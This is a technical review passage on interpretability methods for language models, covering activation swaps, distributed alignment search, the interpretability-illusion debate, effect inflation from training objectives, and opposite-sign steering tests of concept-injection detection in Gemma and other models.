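Luo and colleagues' work suggests a more favourable reading of the Llama result. If the shuffled directions were still partly aligned with the cue direction, they would reproduce some of its effect even if the cue direction were responsible for all of it. Ablation makes this more likely because ablating a direction or its opposite removes the same part of the activation, so opposite signs do not cancel. The cosines between the shuffled and learned directions would help decide between the two readings. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not established that the explanation uses the cue, and does not claim that they rule this out.

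A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. Eftekharizadeh swapped the activation's projection onto the learned direction for its value under a different cue, and the effect was clearly larger than for swaps along shuffled or random directions. All the directions had length one, but the size of a swap depends on how far apart the two projections are. The swap along the learned direction was about three times as large as along the shuffled directions and about twelve times as large as along the random ones, and this difference could by itself explain the larger effect.

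## Does the rest of the activation carry the effect too?

A swap directly tests whether the rest of the activation carries the effect, which neither ablation nor a random direction does. The experimenter takes one vector that produces the behaviour and one that does not, splits each into its projection onto a candidate direction d and the remainder, and exchanges one of the two parts. If d alone explains the behaviour, exchanging the remainders should not change it. Unlike ablation, a swap never sets a projection to an artificial value such as zero, because both parts come from real cases.

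For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that (4, 5) produces the behaviour and (2, 1) does not. Their projections onto d are 6.4 and 2, and their remainders are (0.16, −0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). Replacing the projection of (4, 5) with that of (2, 1) gives (1.36, 1.48), and replacing its remainder instead gives (4.64, 4.52). If the behaviour depends only on the projection onto d, then (1.36, 1.48) should behave exactly like (2, 1), and (4.64, 4.52) like (4, 5).

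### Swapping parts of concept vectors

Macar and colleagues used swaps to test whether one direction explains the detection of injected concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and recorded how often the model reported an injected thought, usually over 100 trials per concept. Detection rates ranged from 100% for "garlic" to zero for "irony" and "silk". Fifty-five concepts had a rate of at least 90%, and 63 had a rate of zero.

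They divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which put 242 in the detected group and 258 in the undetected group. They chose this cut-off by fitting a linear classifier to the concept vectors at a range of values and keeping the value that gave the best separation. That choice slightly favours a linear explanation, but the classifier reached only 75.6% accuracy on concepts it had not seen, where chance is 50%.

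The direction d was the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. Each concept then received either the projection onto d or the remainder from a random concept in the other group.

| Group | No swap | Projection swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Undetected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping projections and swapping remainders each closed between 38% and 47% of the gap in detection rate between the two groups. If detection depended only on the projection onto d, swapping projections would have exchanged the two rates, taking the detected concepts to about 9% and the undetected ones to about 66%, and swapping remainders would have changed neither rate. Macar and colleagues conclude that the projection and the remainder both carry information relevant to detection, in similar amounts.

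The four swapped results contain only two kinds of hybrid. A detected concept with a new remainder and an undetected concept with a new projection both combine a detected concept's projection with an undetected concept's remainder. With random partners, their rates should match on average, but they were 44.4% and 34.2%. The two rates for the opposite hybrid should also match, but they were 39.0% and 32.8%. Given these gaps of 6 to 10 points, we can't conclude much from the slightly larger effect of the projection. The gaps are too small to explain why the results are so far from the prediction of 66% for one kind of hybrid and 9% for the other.

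### A tilted direction

A single direction other than the one Macar and colleagues tested could still govern detection. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the projection onto w = (1, 1)/√2, but the experimenter tests d = (1, 0). The vector (2, 2) has a projection of 2.83 onto w, and (0, 0) has a projection of zero. Replacing the projection of (2, 2) onto d with that of (0, 0) gives (0, 2), and replacing the remainder instead gives (2, 0). Both results have a projection of 1.41 onto w, half the original. The two parts would therefore seem equally important to the experimenter, even though the behaviour depends on a single direction.

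In general, if Δ is the difference between the two vectors, a swap along d changes the projection onto w by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

which here is 0.71 × (−2) = −1.41. The remainder supplies whatever is left of the full change, w·Δ. A swap that fails to transfer the whole effect therefore refutes the one-direction account only for d.

The experiment on Gemma differs slightly from this example because its d was the difference in means. Removing the projection onto d leaves both groups with the same average remainder, so exchanging remainders can't change a group's average projection onto any w, but it can still change the detection rate. Suppose the model detects a vector whenever its coordinates add up to more than zero. The detected vectors are (3, −2) and (−1, 2), and the undetected ones are (1, −2) and (−3, 2). The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means lies along (1, 0), while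 detection depends on the projection onto (1, 1).

Across all possible partners, swapping remainders lowers detection in the first group from 100% to 75%, because some vectors lose the second coordinate that made up for a low first coordinate. Swapping projections lowers it to 25%. If the second coordinate took ten widely spaced values instead of two, detection would fall to 55% after swapping remainders and 45% after swapping projections. A single direction can therefore produce nearly equal effects from the two swaps, even when the experimenter tests the exact difference in means, as long as individual vectors vary enough.

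Swaps can also test one-direction accounts without guessing w. The two hybrids made from a pair of vectors have the same sum as the original pair, so their projections onto any w also have the same sum. The hybrids therefore can't both have larger projections than both originals, or both have smaller ones. If the model detected both hybrids clearly more often than either original, or clearly less often, no monotone one-direction account could be correct. The average detection rates in Gemma all lie between those of the original groups, so they don't rule these accounts out, but averages could hide individual pairs that do.

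### Repeating the swap with a better predictor

Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction fitted directly to the detection rates. They used ridge regression, which fits a vector so that projections onto it predict each concept's rate, and penalises long vectors to limit overfitting. If a single direction governs detection, the fitted direction might be closer to it than the difference in means is.

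| Group | No swap | Projection swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected concepts | 65.3% | 49.6% | 31.6% |
| Undetected concepts | 9.2% | 17.9% | 36.0% |

The ridge direction had a smaller effect than the difference in means. Swapping projections onto it moved the detected group by 16 points rather than 27, and the undetected group by 9 rather than 25. In both groups, swapping the remainders had a larger effect than swapping the projections. This counts against the simplest defence of the one-direction account, that a more carefully chosen direction would have made the remainder irrelevant.

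It still leaves room for a third direction, because the data do not determine w well. Each concept vector has 5,376 numbers, and there are only 500 concepts. Unless some of the vectors are combinations of others, there is a direction whose projection reproduces all 500 detection rates exactly, whatever the mechanism. The penalty in ridge regression determines which direction is fitted, and it favours those along which the concept vectors vary a lot. A rough calculation from the vectors' lengths suggests that the chosen penalty shrinks the fitted weight by about 40% along a direction of average variation, by more along directions with less variation, and by less than 1% along the direction with the most. If the model uses a direction along which the vectors vary little, the ridge estimate would be tilted away from it.

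The swaps could help narrow this down. The hybrids are combinations of the original concept vectors, so they lie in the same space of at most 500 dimensions, and the two experiments could supply up to 2,000 of them with measured detection rates. If a direction fits the original 500 rates by accident, there is no reason to expect it to fit the hybrids too. Fitting one direction to the original vectors and hybrids together, then checking it on hybrids left out of the fit, would test far more candidates than the two that Macar and colleagues tried.

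### Learning which direction to swap

Another solution is to let the swap choose the direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. It starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network follows, such as "compute A, compute B, then combine them", and works with pairs of inputs, a base and a source:

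1. Run the network on both inputs and record an activation from each run.
2. Rotate both activations into new coordinates.
3. Replace one or more of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with what the hypothesis predicts for the base with the source's value of A.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more often.

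Their first example shows why the rotation matters. A small network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20°, adds the two rotated numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should give "true". But replacing the first rotated number with the source's gives −0.26, which means "false", so someone who tested only individual neurons would conclude that the network does not keep its inputs separate. After rotating back by 20°, every swap gives the right answer, so that conclusion is wrong for the same reason as in the tilted example.

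The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on a task that compares two pairs of items and one about whether one sentence follows from another. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many coordinates to swap as well as which ones, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that sets aside a subspace for activity with no effect on behaviour.

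A perfect score does not guarantee that the swapped part represents what the experimenter intended. In the sentence task, the swapped part seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that it stored the identities of the two words side by side, but not the relation between them.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A more serious objection is that a learned direction may change the model's behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The learned direction combines two others, neither of which could produce the effect alone. The first is causally disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, meaning that a change in its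 value would affect later layers but the value is the same for both inputs. Swapping values along the sum of the two directions changes the dormant one by an amount that depends on the difference along the disconnected one.

They illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

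Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The table shows the result of swapping the projection onto various directions.

| Direction | Activation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

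The last direction has no component along the neuron that carries the signal, but the swap still transfers the entire effect. The direction also passes the other half of the swap test, since keeping the base's projection onto it and taking the source's remainder gives (3, −2, 5), which leaves the output at 1. A perfect result from both swaps therefore does not show that the network reads the direction tested. This network's output depends only on the projection onto (0, 2, 1). The swaps cannot distinguish the two directions because natural inputs move the activation only along (1, 0, 1).

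Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The input is a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, that stops just before the name of the person John gave something to. The right completion is the name that appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads pass along information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately, contributes very little. That MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

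They used DAS to find a direction for name order inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The figures measure how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed.

| Part swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
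| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping along the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, but most of that effect disappeared when they left out the disconnected part. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. In the residual stream, the effect survived without the disconnected part, though "connected" there means only that the three attention heads known to use this information can read it. The residual stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention was most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They therefore accept the residual stream direction as faithful and recommend applying DAS there, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the residual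 stream and can't bypass the swap.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two genuine signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions exist regardless of what the layer has learned.

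### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), led by two of the researchers behind DAS, disputes both the definition and the evidence. It argues that activations naturally vary along directions that do not affect later layers, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. It concludes that such a part reflects the network's geometry and should not be called an "illusion".

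Wu and colleagues support this with the three-neuron network. The third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal, also has a disconnected part. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. When they swapped only the connected part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction kept 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion.

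The figure of 20% depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the apparent illusion worse. But in this network the rescaled swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third neuron keeps its full effect. The illusory direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine direction. The test can't distinguish the two directions either way, because the network has only one output and the connected part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not for the reason they give. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the connected part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

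Their objections to the experiments are partly about measurement. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any structure. They also note that a large percentage change in a logit difference can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes almost half of a strong preference is significant even if the answer rarely changes.

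Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues also looked for directions that change a fact, for instance making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model give the one answer used in training. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

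The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the network. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task and got an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order.

### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the GPT-2 results, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation. This happens often, and Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why. For a small change, the effect on a logit difference is approximately g·Δ, where g is the gradient and Δ is the difference between the source and base activations. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an effect of the opposite sign.

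In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a movie review and has to choose between "great" and "terrible". They define the effect of replacing the review as 1. Swapping the whole final activation also has an effect of exactly 1, but swapping only the component along a direction learned by DAS has an effect of 3.0. So, to a first approximation, the rest of the activation must contribute −2.0.

The negative contribution need not come from a separate mechanism. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along (1, 0), the only direction in which the inputs differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and g, (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. This swap moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35) from the base. The inputs don't differ in the second coordinate, but the swap increases it by 0.35, which also raises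 the output. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.21 only because it moves the second coordinate back.

How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction the output reads. When all pairs of inputs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect of a swap along one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

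This ratio is 1.21 at 45°, 1.5 at 60°, and 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle they measured just before the output. At 90°, which is the case of the dormant pathway, the whole swap has no effect, but a swap along the halfway direction still has one.

### The training objective chooses the effect

DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. This rewards a larger effect even after the swap has matched the effect of replacing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that an objective that rewards only a larger effect selects the direction with the largest effect, and cross-entropy is close to such an objective.

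At the final activation, the effect of swapping the whole activation is known exactly. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its typical effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a loss that targeted the effect of the whole swap typically gave a result within 3% of it. Only the loss had changed, so it must have caused the excess.

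An opposing effect of the noun can't explain the excess. Some of the tasks changed the noun along with the subject's number, for example from "minister" to "senators", so the rest of the activation could have contained a second feature with a real opposing effect. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess was about the same size.

Earlier in the network, the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. A site is one part of the sentence at one layer in one task. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect even though the whole swap had no significant positive effect. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the effect of replacing the input. Much of the excess came from attention. A learned direction can make later tokens attend more to the edited position, even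 where the natural difference between the inputs would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while the whole swaps kept 90% of their total effect.

This does not require training. In most tasks, the difference in means and the average gradient could also be computed at each site. Swaps along these two directions had, respectively, 0.88 and 0.93 times the total effect of swapping the whole activation, and swaps along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect.

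CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, ranks DAS first by the size of its effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, and that it was the only method that consistently scored higher than the whole swap. The ranking therefore favours the method that optimises for the largest effect, which may not be the one that best isolates a concept. Interchange accuracy can hide this excess effect, because if the whole swap already gives the right answer on every pair, a learned direction with three times the effect also scores 100%.

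### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same site, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it. If the multiple is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
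3. If the whole swap has no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of the check on the movie review, which begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". It gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of replacing the review.

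| Site | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Final activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 looks like a more important site than "sweet" at layer 8 when only the learned direction is swapped, but swapping the whole activation reverses the order. Nearly all of the learned effect at "cherished" came from attention, while the excess at the final activation came only from geometry.

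The check measures only the size of an effect, which is not always enough. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. In GPT-2's residual stream, the check would flag an excess for the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful, which scores 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation also gives only the net effect, so it would show no effect at a site containing two signals that cancel. And because the reference includes at most one other part of the sentence, it can miss an effect that needs three or more parts.

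This kind of inflation is less likely in the swaps on Gemma, because Macar and colleagues did not train either direction to make a swap more effective. If detection rates were additive, the effects of swapping the projection and the remainder would sum to the whole gap between the groups. With the difference in means, they sum to about 85% of the gap in both groups, and neither swap shifts detection in the opposite direction. With the ridge direction, they sum to 88% for detected concepts and 63% for undetected ones. Detection rates are not a linear function of the injected vector, so some shortfall is unsurprising. The main doubt about these swaps is still whether swapping the remainder would have had no effect if the direction had been better chosen. That doubt does not apply to a test that injects a vector and its exact opposite, because that test needs no candidate direction.

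## Do opposite pushes have opposite effects?

An experimenter can inject a vector and then its opposite to test the one-direction account without guessing the direction. If a model never reports an injected thought when there is none, and the chance of a report can only rise with the projection onto some direction w, then a vector with a projection of zero or less can't trigger a report. At least one of the two opposite vectors has such a projection, so at most one can trigger a report. For any two concept vectors A and B, A − B and B − A are opposites.

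For example, if A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 2), then A − B = (2, −1) and B − A = (−2, 1). Their projections onto (0.6, 0.8) are 0.4 and −0.4, and their projections onto (0, 1) are −1 and 1. For any w, at most one of the two vectors should work, and the choice of w determines which.

An estimated direction can also have the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction distinguished examples of the concept well, but steering along it had the opposite of the intended effect. A wrong sign does not affect the opposite-sign test, which steers along both v and −v. Because these are equally long, length cannot explain why one works and the other does not.

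A − B and B − A have to be tested on the same prompt. If A − B worked on one prompt and B − A on another, a single direction could still be responsible, because the two vectors would be added to different activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked on average with all seven prompt types tested, but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

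The experimenter also has to compare each vector with its opposite, because average rates are not enough. Lindsey found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals in Claude, but this doesn't rule out the one-direction account. If half the concepts have positive projections onto w and half have negative ones, reversing every vector changes which concepts work and leaves the overall rate the same.

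### Opposite vectors in Gemma

Macar and colleagues ran the test on Gemma3-27B with differences between concept vectors. They drew 1,000 random pairs from the detected concepts and 1,000 from the undetected ones, using the same partition as in their swaps. Both A − B and B − A triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs of detected concepts and 3.2% of the pairs of undetected ones. The prompt varied only in its trial number, from 1 to 10, and the model gave no false positives in that range. (The range matters, because "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.)

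A monotone one-direction account predicts that both opposite vectors will trigger detection in almost no pairs in either group. The pairs are not independent, because each concept appears in about eight of them, but 233 exceptions in 1,000 are still far too many to dismiss. Macar and colleagues do not say how often a vector must produce a report to count as triggering detection, and the percentages depend on that threshold. The other 76.7% of pairs are not evidence for a single direction, since many mechanisms would respond to only one of two opposite vectors, or to neither.

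Detected concepts tend to have high projections onto the difference-in-means direction from the swap experiments, so subtracting one detected concept from another (A − B) partly cancels those projections. The model must often be responding to something other than this direction.

Macar and colleagues removed the projection onto that direction from the vectors of the detected concepts, then computed the first three principal components of what was left. They labelled each component using the tokens it promotes, the concepts at its two ends, and the text the model writes when steered along it.

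| Axis | Share of remaining variance | Concepts at the negative end | Concepts at the positive end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual to formal | 19.6% | boxes, football, cooking | ribosomes, enzymes, hypotheses |
| Concrete to abstract | 12.0% | eagles, falcons, ravens | frustration, probability, causality |
| Emotions to careers | 8.4% | regret, boredom, guilt | journalists, surgeons, economists |

Steering in either direction along any of the three axes triggered detection. For a monotone account to explain this, "more formal" and "more casual" would have to be the same kind of push.

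### A single direction without a sign

One direction can still explain these results if the model responds to the size of the projection w·v and ignores its sign. Suppose the model reports a thought whenever w·v is above 2 or below −2. Then it always reports a thought for both A − B and B − A, or for neither.

This rule predicts the difference between the two groups. Undetected concepts all have projections between −2 and 2, so the projections of any two are usually close. Two detected concepts with projections of 3 and −3 differ by 6.

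The three axes don't rule it out either, because w may have a component along each of them. But combining pushes can test the rule. Suppose the model starts to report a thought at strength 2 along the first axis and strength 3 along the second. These two pushes then have equal-sized projections onto w, which should add up to double the size if they have the same sign and cancel if they have opposite signs. Reversing one push switches between these cases, so the model should detect nothing for one of the two combinations, however much the experimenter scales it up. If the model detected both combinations, a single direction could not explain the result, even with the sign ignored. Macar and colleagues report pushes along one axis at a time, which can't settle this.

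### Does any large disturbance work?

The other possibility is that direction hardly matters, and any large enough disturbance weakens the model's default "no". *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives an extreme version, in which a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything about the model's own state. In a milder version, the disturbance would make the model less confident in general, shrinking the logit difference between "yes" and "no" towards zero.

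Normalisation can give opposite pushes the same effect. Suppose the activation is (−3, 0), and a negative first coordinate favours "no". Rescaling it to length one makes the first coordinate −1. Adding either (0, 4) or (0, −4) to the original activation gives a vector of length 5, whose first coordinate after rescaling is only −0.6. Both pushes weaken the "no", although neither has a component along the direction that separates the answers.

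Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the strength grows in either direction, a transformer's logits stop depending on the prompt and approach values set by the steering vector alone. The "no" that the prompt would have produced therefore disappears. With the kind of normalisation Gemma uses, the limits for v and −v are exact opposites, so at most one of them can favour "yes" over "no". A general disturbance can weaken "no" in both directions, but at extreme strengths it can't leave "yes" ahead in both.

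Several results from Gemma suggest that a general disturbance is not the whole explanation. At the same strength, the model detected some concepts nearly every time and never detected 63 others. Vector length does not explain this difference. Macar and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.151 between length and detection rate, so longer vectors were detected slightly less often. After they controlled for the projection onto the difference in means, the correlation became 0.161, which is still weak.

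The paper does not report rescaling the difference vectors, which are usually longer than the vectors they come from. Two vectors of length L with cosine c differ by a vector of length L√(2 − 2c). The concept vectors have an average length of 4,664 and an average cosine of 0.032, so a typical difference has a length of about 6,490. The opposite-sign test therefore pushed the model about 39% further than an ordinary injection did. The extra length makes a push more likely to have an effect by disturbing the model in general, but it can't make v and −v behave differently.

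The undetected concepts are a useful control because the differences between their vectors are also longer than ordinary concept vectors, yet both signs worked in only 3.2% of pairs. If length were enough to make both signs work, the two groups should have had similar rates, unless the undetected concepts' vectors are much more alike, which would make their differences much shorter. Macar and colleagues report the average cosine for all 500 concepts together, but not for each group.

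Vectors of equal length can still disrupt the model by different amounts, and these were not matched for their effect on unrelated outputs, as Luo and colleagues' were. The vectors for the 63 undetected concepts might disturb the model less. That would fit "silk", where a sample reply contains a plain denial and no trace of the concept. It fits "mirrors" less well, because the model denied detecting anything but then wrote about the limitations of self-perception, so the vector had influenced its text. These are single replies, but they suggest that a vector can noticeably disturb the model without the model reporting it.

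### Random vectors in other models

Random vectors test the same idea more directly, and the results differ between set-ups. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below 10%, the level expected from guessing among the positions. We would expect roughly this result if random vectors left the default answer of "none" in place, because a model that always answered "none" would score zero on these trials.

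The comparison favours the concepts because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts and kept only the 300 that the models located most accurately. Their comparison of better and worse concepts avoids part of this problem, and it shows that the direction of the injected change mattered more than its size. In the attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position, the largest component of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the better concepts, but the heads' queries, the vectors they use to search earlier tokens, picked it up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

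In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a model can respond to random vectors too. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, a base model, which one it was. Half the trials used concept vectors and half used random ones. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the vector was four times as long as a typical activation and was added at the first layer. It must therefore have located at least 79% of the random vectors, even if it located every concept vector. When they added vectors a few layers later, overall accuracy was only 37.7%.

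Their model had to choose a sentence and could not answer "none", so it did not have to overcome a default tendency to deny that anything was wrong. Random disturbances can evidently leave a trace that a model can use to answer a question, but they may still be poor at making it report unprompted that something is wrong.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how often a behaviour occurs at each strength along one vector. Macar and colleagues measured one along the main direction by injecting

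v = μ₀ + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₀ is the average vector of the undetected concepts and μ₁ that of the detected ones. Detection followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends, and reached 50% at α ≈ 1.15.

A single direction can make the probability of a report level off under strong pushes, because probability can't exceed 100%, so a flat top doesn't by itself indicate a threshold mechanism. Suppose the log-odds of a report are −4 + 2α, where α is the strength of the push. The log-odds rise steadily with α, but the probability goes from 1.8% at α = 0 to 50% at α = 2 and 98.2% at α = 4, after which it can barely rise further.

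Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive the same curve by assuming that one direction represents a concept, so that steering changes the log-odds in proportion to its strength. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by asking whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so pushing the model towards "yes" would not have made its answers match the persona more often overall. A formula combining steering strength with the number of examples in the prompt predicted the model's answers at held-out strengths with an average correlation of 0.98. The pattern did not hold at larger strengths.

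The position of Gemma's curve is harder to reconcile with a single direction than its shape is. At α = 1, the injected vector is the average of the detected concepts' vectors, so its projection onto any w is the average of theirs. Those concepts have an average detection rate of 66.1%, and each has a rate of at least 32%. If detection were a logistic function of one projection, the average vector would therefore be detected at least 66.1% of the time. But the curve does not reach 50% until α = 1.15. If the curve is nearly logistic and the injection strength is the usual one, as this calculation assumes, the parts of the vectors that cancel in the average must have been helping detection.

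A curve that rises and then falls contradicts a monotone account at those strengths, but it does not always require a complicated mechanism. Suppose a model chooses between three answers whose logits all change linearly with the strength:

| Strength | Logit of "no" | Logit of "maybe" | Logit of "yes" | Chance of "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −6 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 57.6% |
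| 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11.9% |

As the push gets stronger, "maybe" first becomes more likely than "no" and then less likely than "yes". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls like this in a simplified model with linear logits, and observe the same pattern in real language models. Detection can also fall at high strengths because the text becomes incoherent, and Macar and colleagues score incoherent text as no detection.

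When all logits are linear in the injection strength, the logarithm of a token's probability is a straight line minus a convex function, so its curve can have one peak but never a valley. A behaviour whose rate is zero without an injection and rises at both positive and negative strengths therefore requires a nonlinear step between the injection and the logits, unless several tokens can express it. For example, a model might begin its report with "Yes" at positive strengths and "Oh" at negative ones, and the sum of the two tokens' probabilities can have a valley. Gemma's reports do begin in different ways, so detection rates alone do not rule this out.

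Valleys can also occur on one side of zero. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a vector for eagerness to use tools that worsened performance at medium strengths and produced a stable new behaviour at high ones. A test at only a few widely spaced strengths could easily have missed this pattern.

### Features that hold the answer at "no"

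Macar and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce a valley. They injected concepts at layer 37 and replaced the output of each later MLP with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when copied from a run with an injection into a run without one.

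To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are separately trained substitutes that express an MLP's output as a sum of many features. Each feature writes along its own fixed direction, scaled by its activity. They multiplied each feature's activity by how strongly its direction favours "yes" over "no", and selected the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "no", which they call *gates*.

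Many gates are most active without an injection and become less active as the experimenter pushes further in either direction, so their curves look like an upside-down V. The highest-ranked gate normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no". When an injection suppresses the gates, the default denial weakens and the model can report a thought.

A single feature can't produce this curve by itself, because its activity only rises or only falls along any line. The gate needs input from earlier features that respond to different directions. Suppose one earlier feature measures max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), and the gate's activity is 10 minus twice their sum. The gate is at 10 when x is zero and at 4 when x is either 3 or −3. With two more features for y, a push of 3 in either direction along both axes brings the gate to −2, or to zero if activity cannot be negative. Under the rule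 that uses the size of one projection, the two pushes would cancel for one choice of signs.

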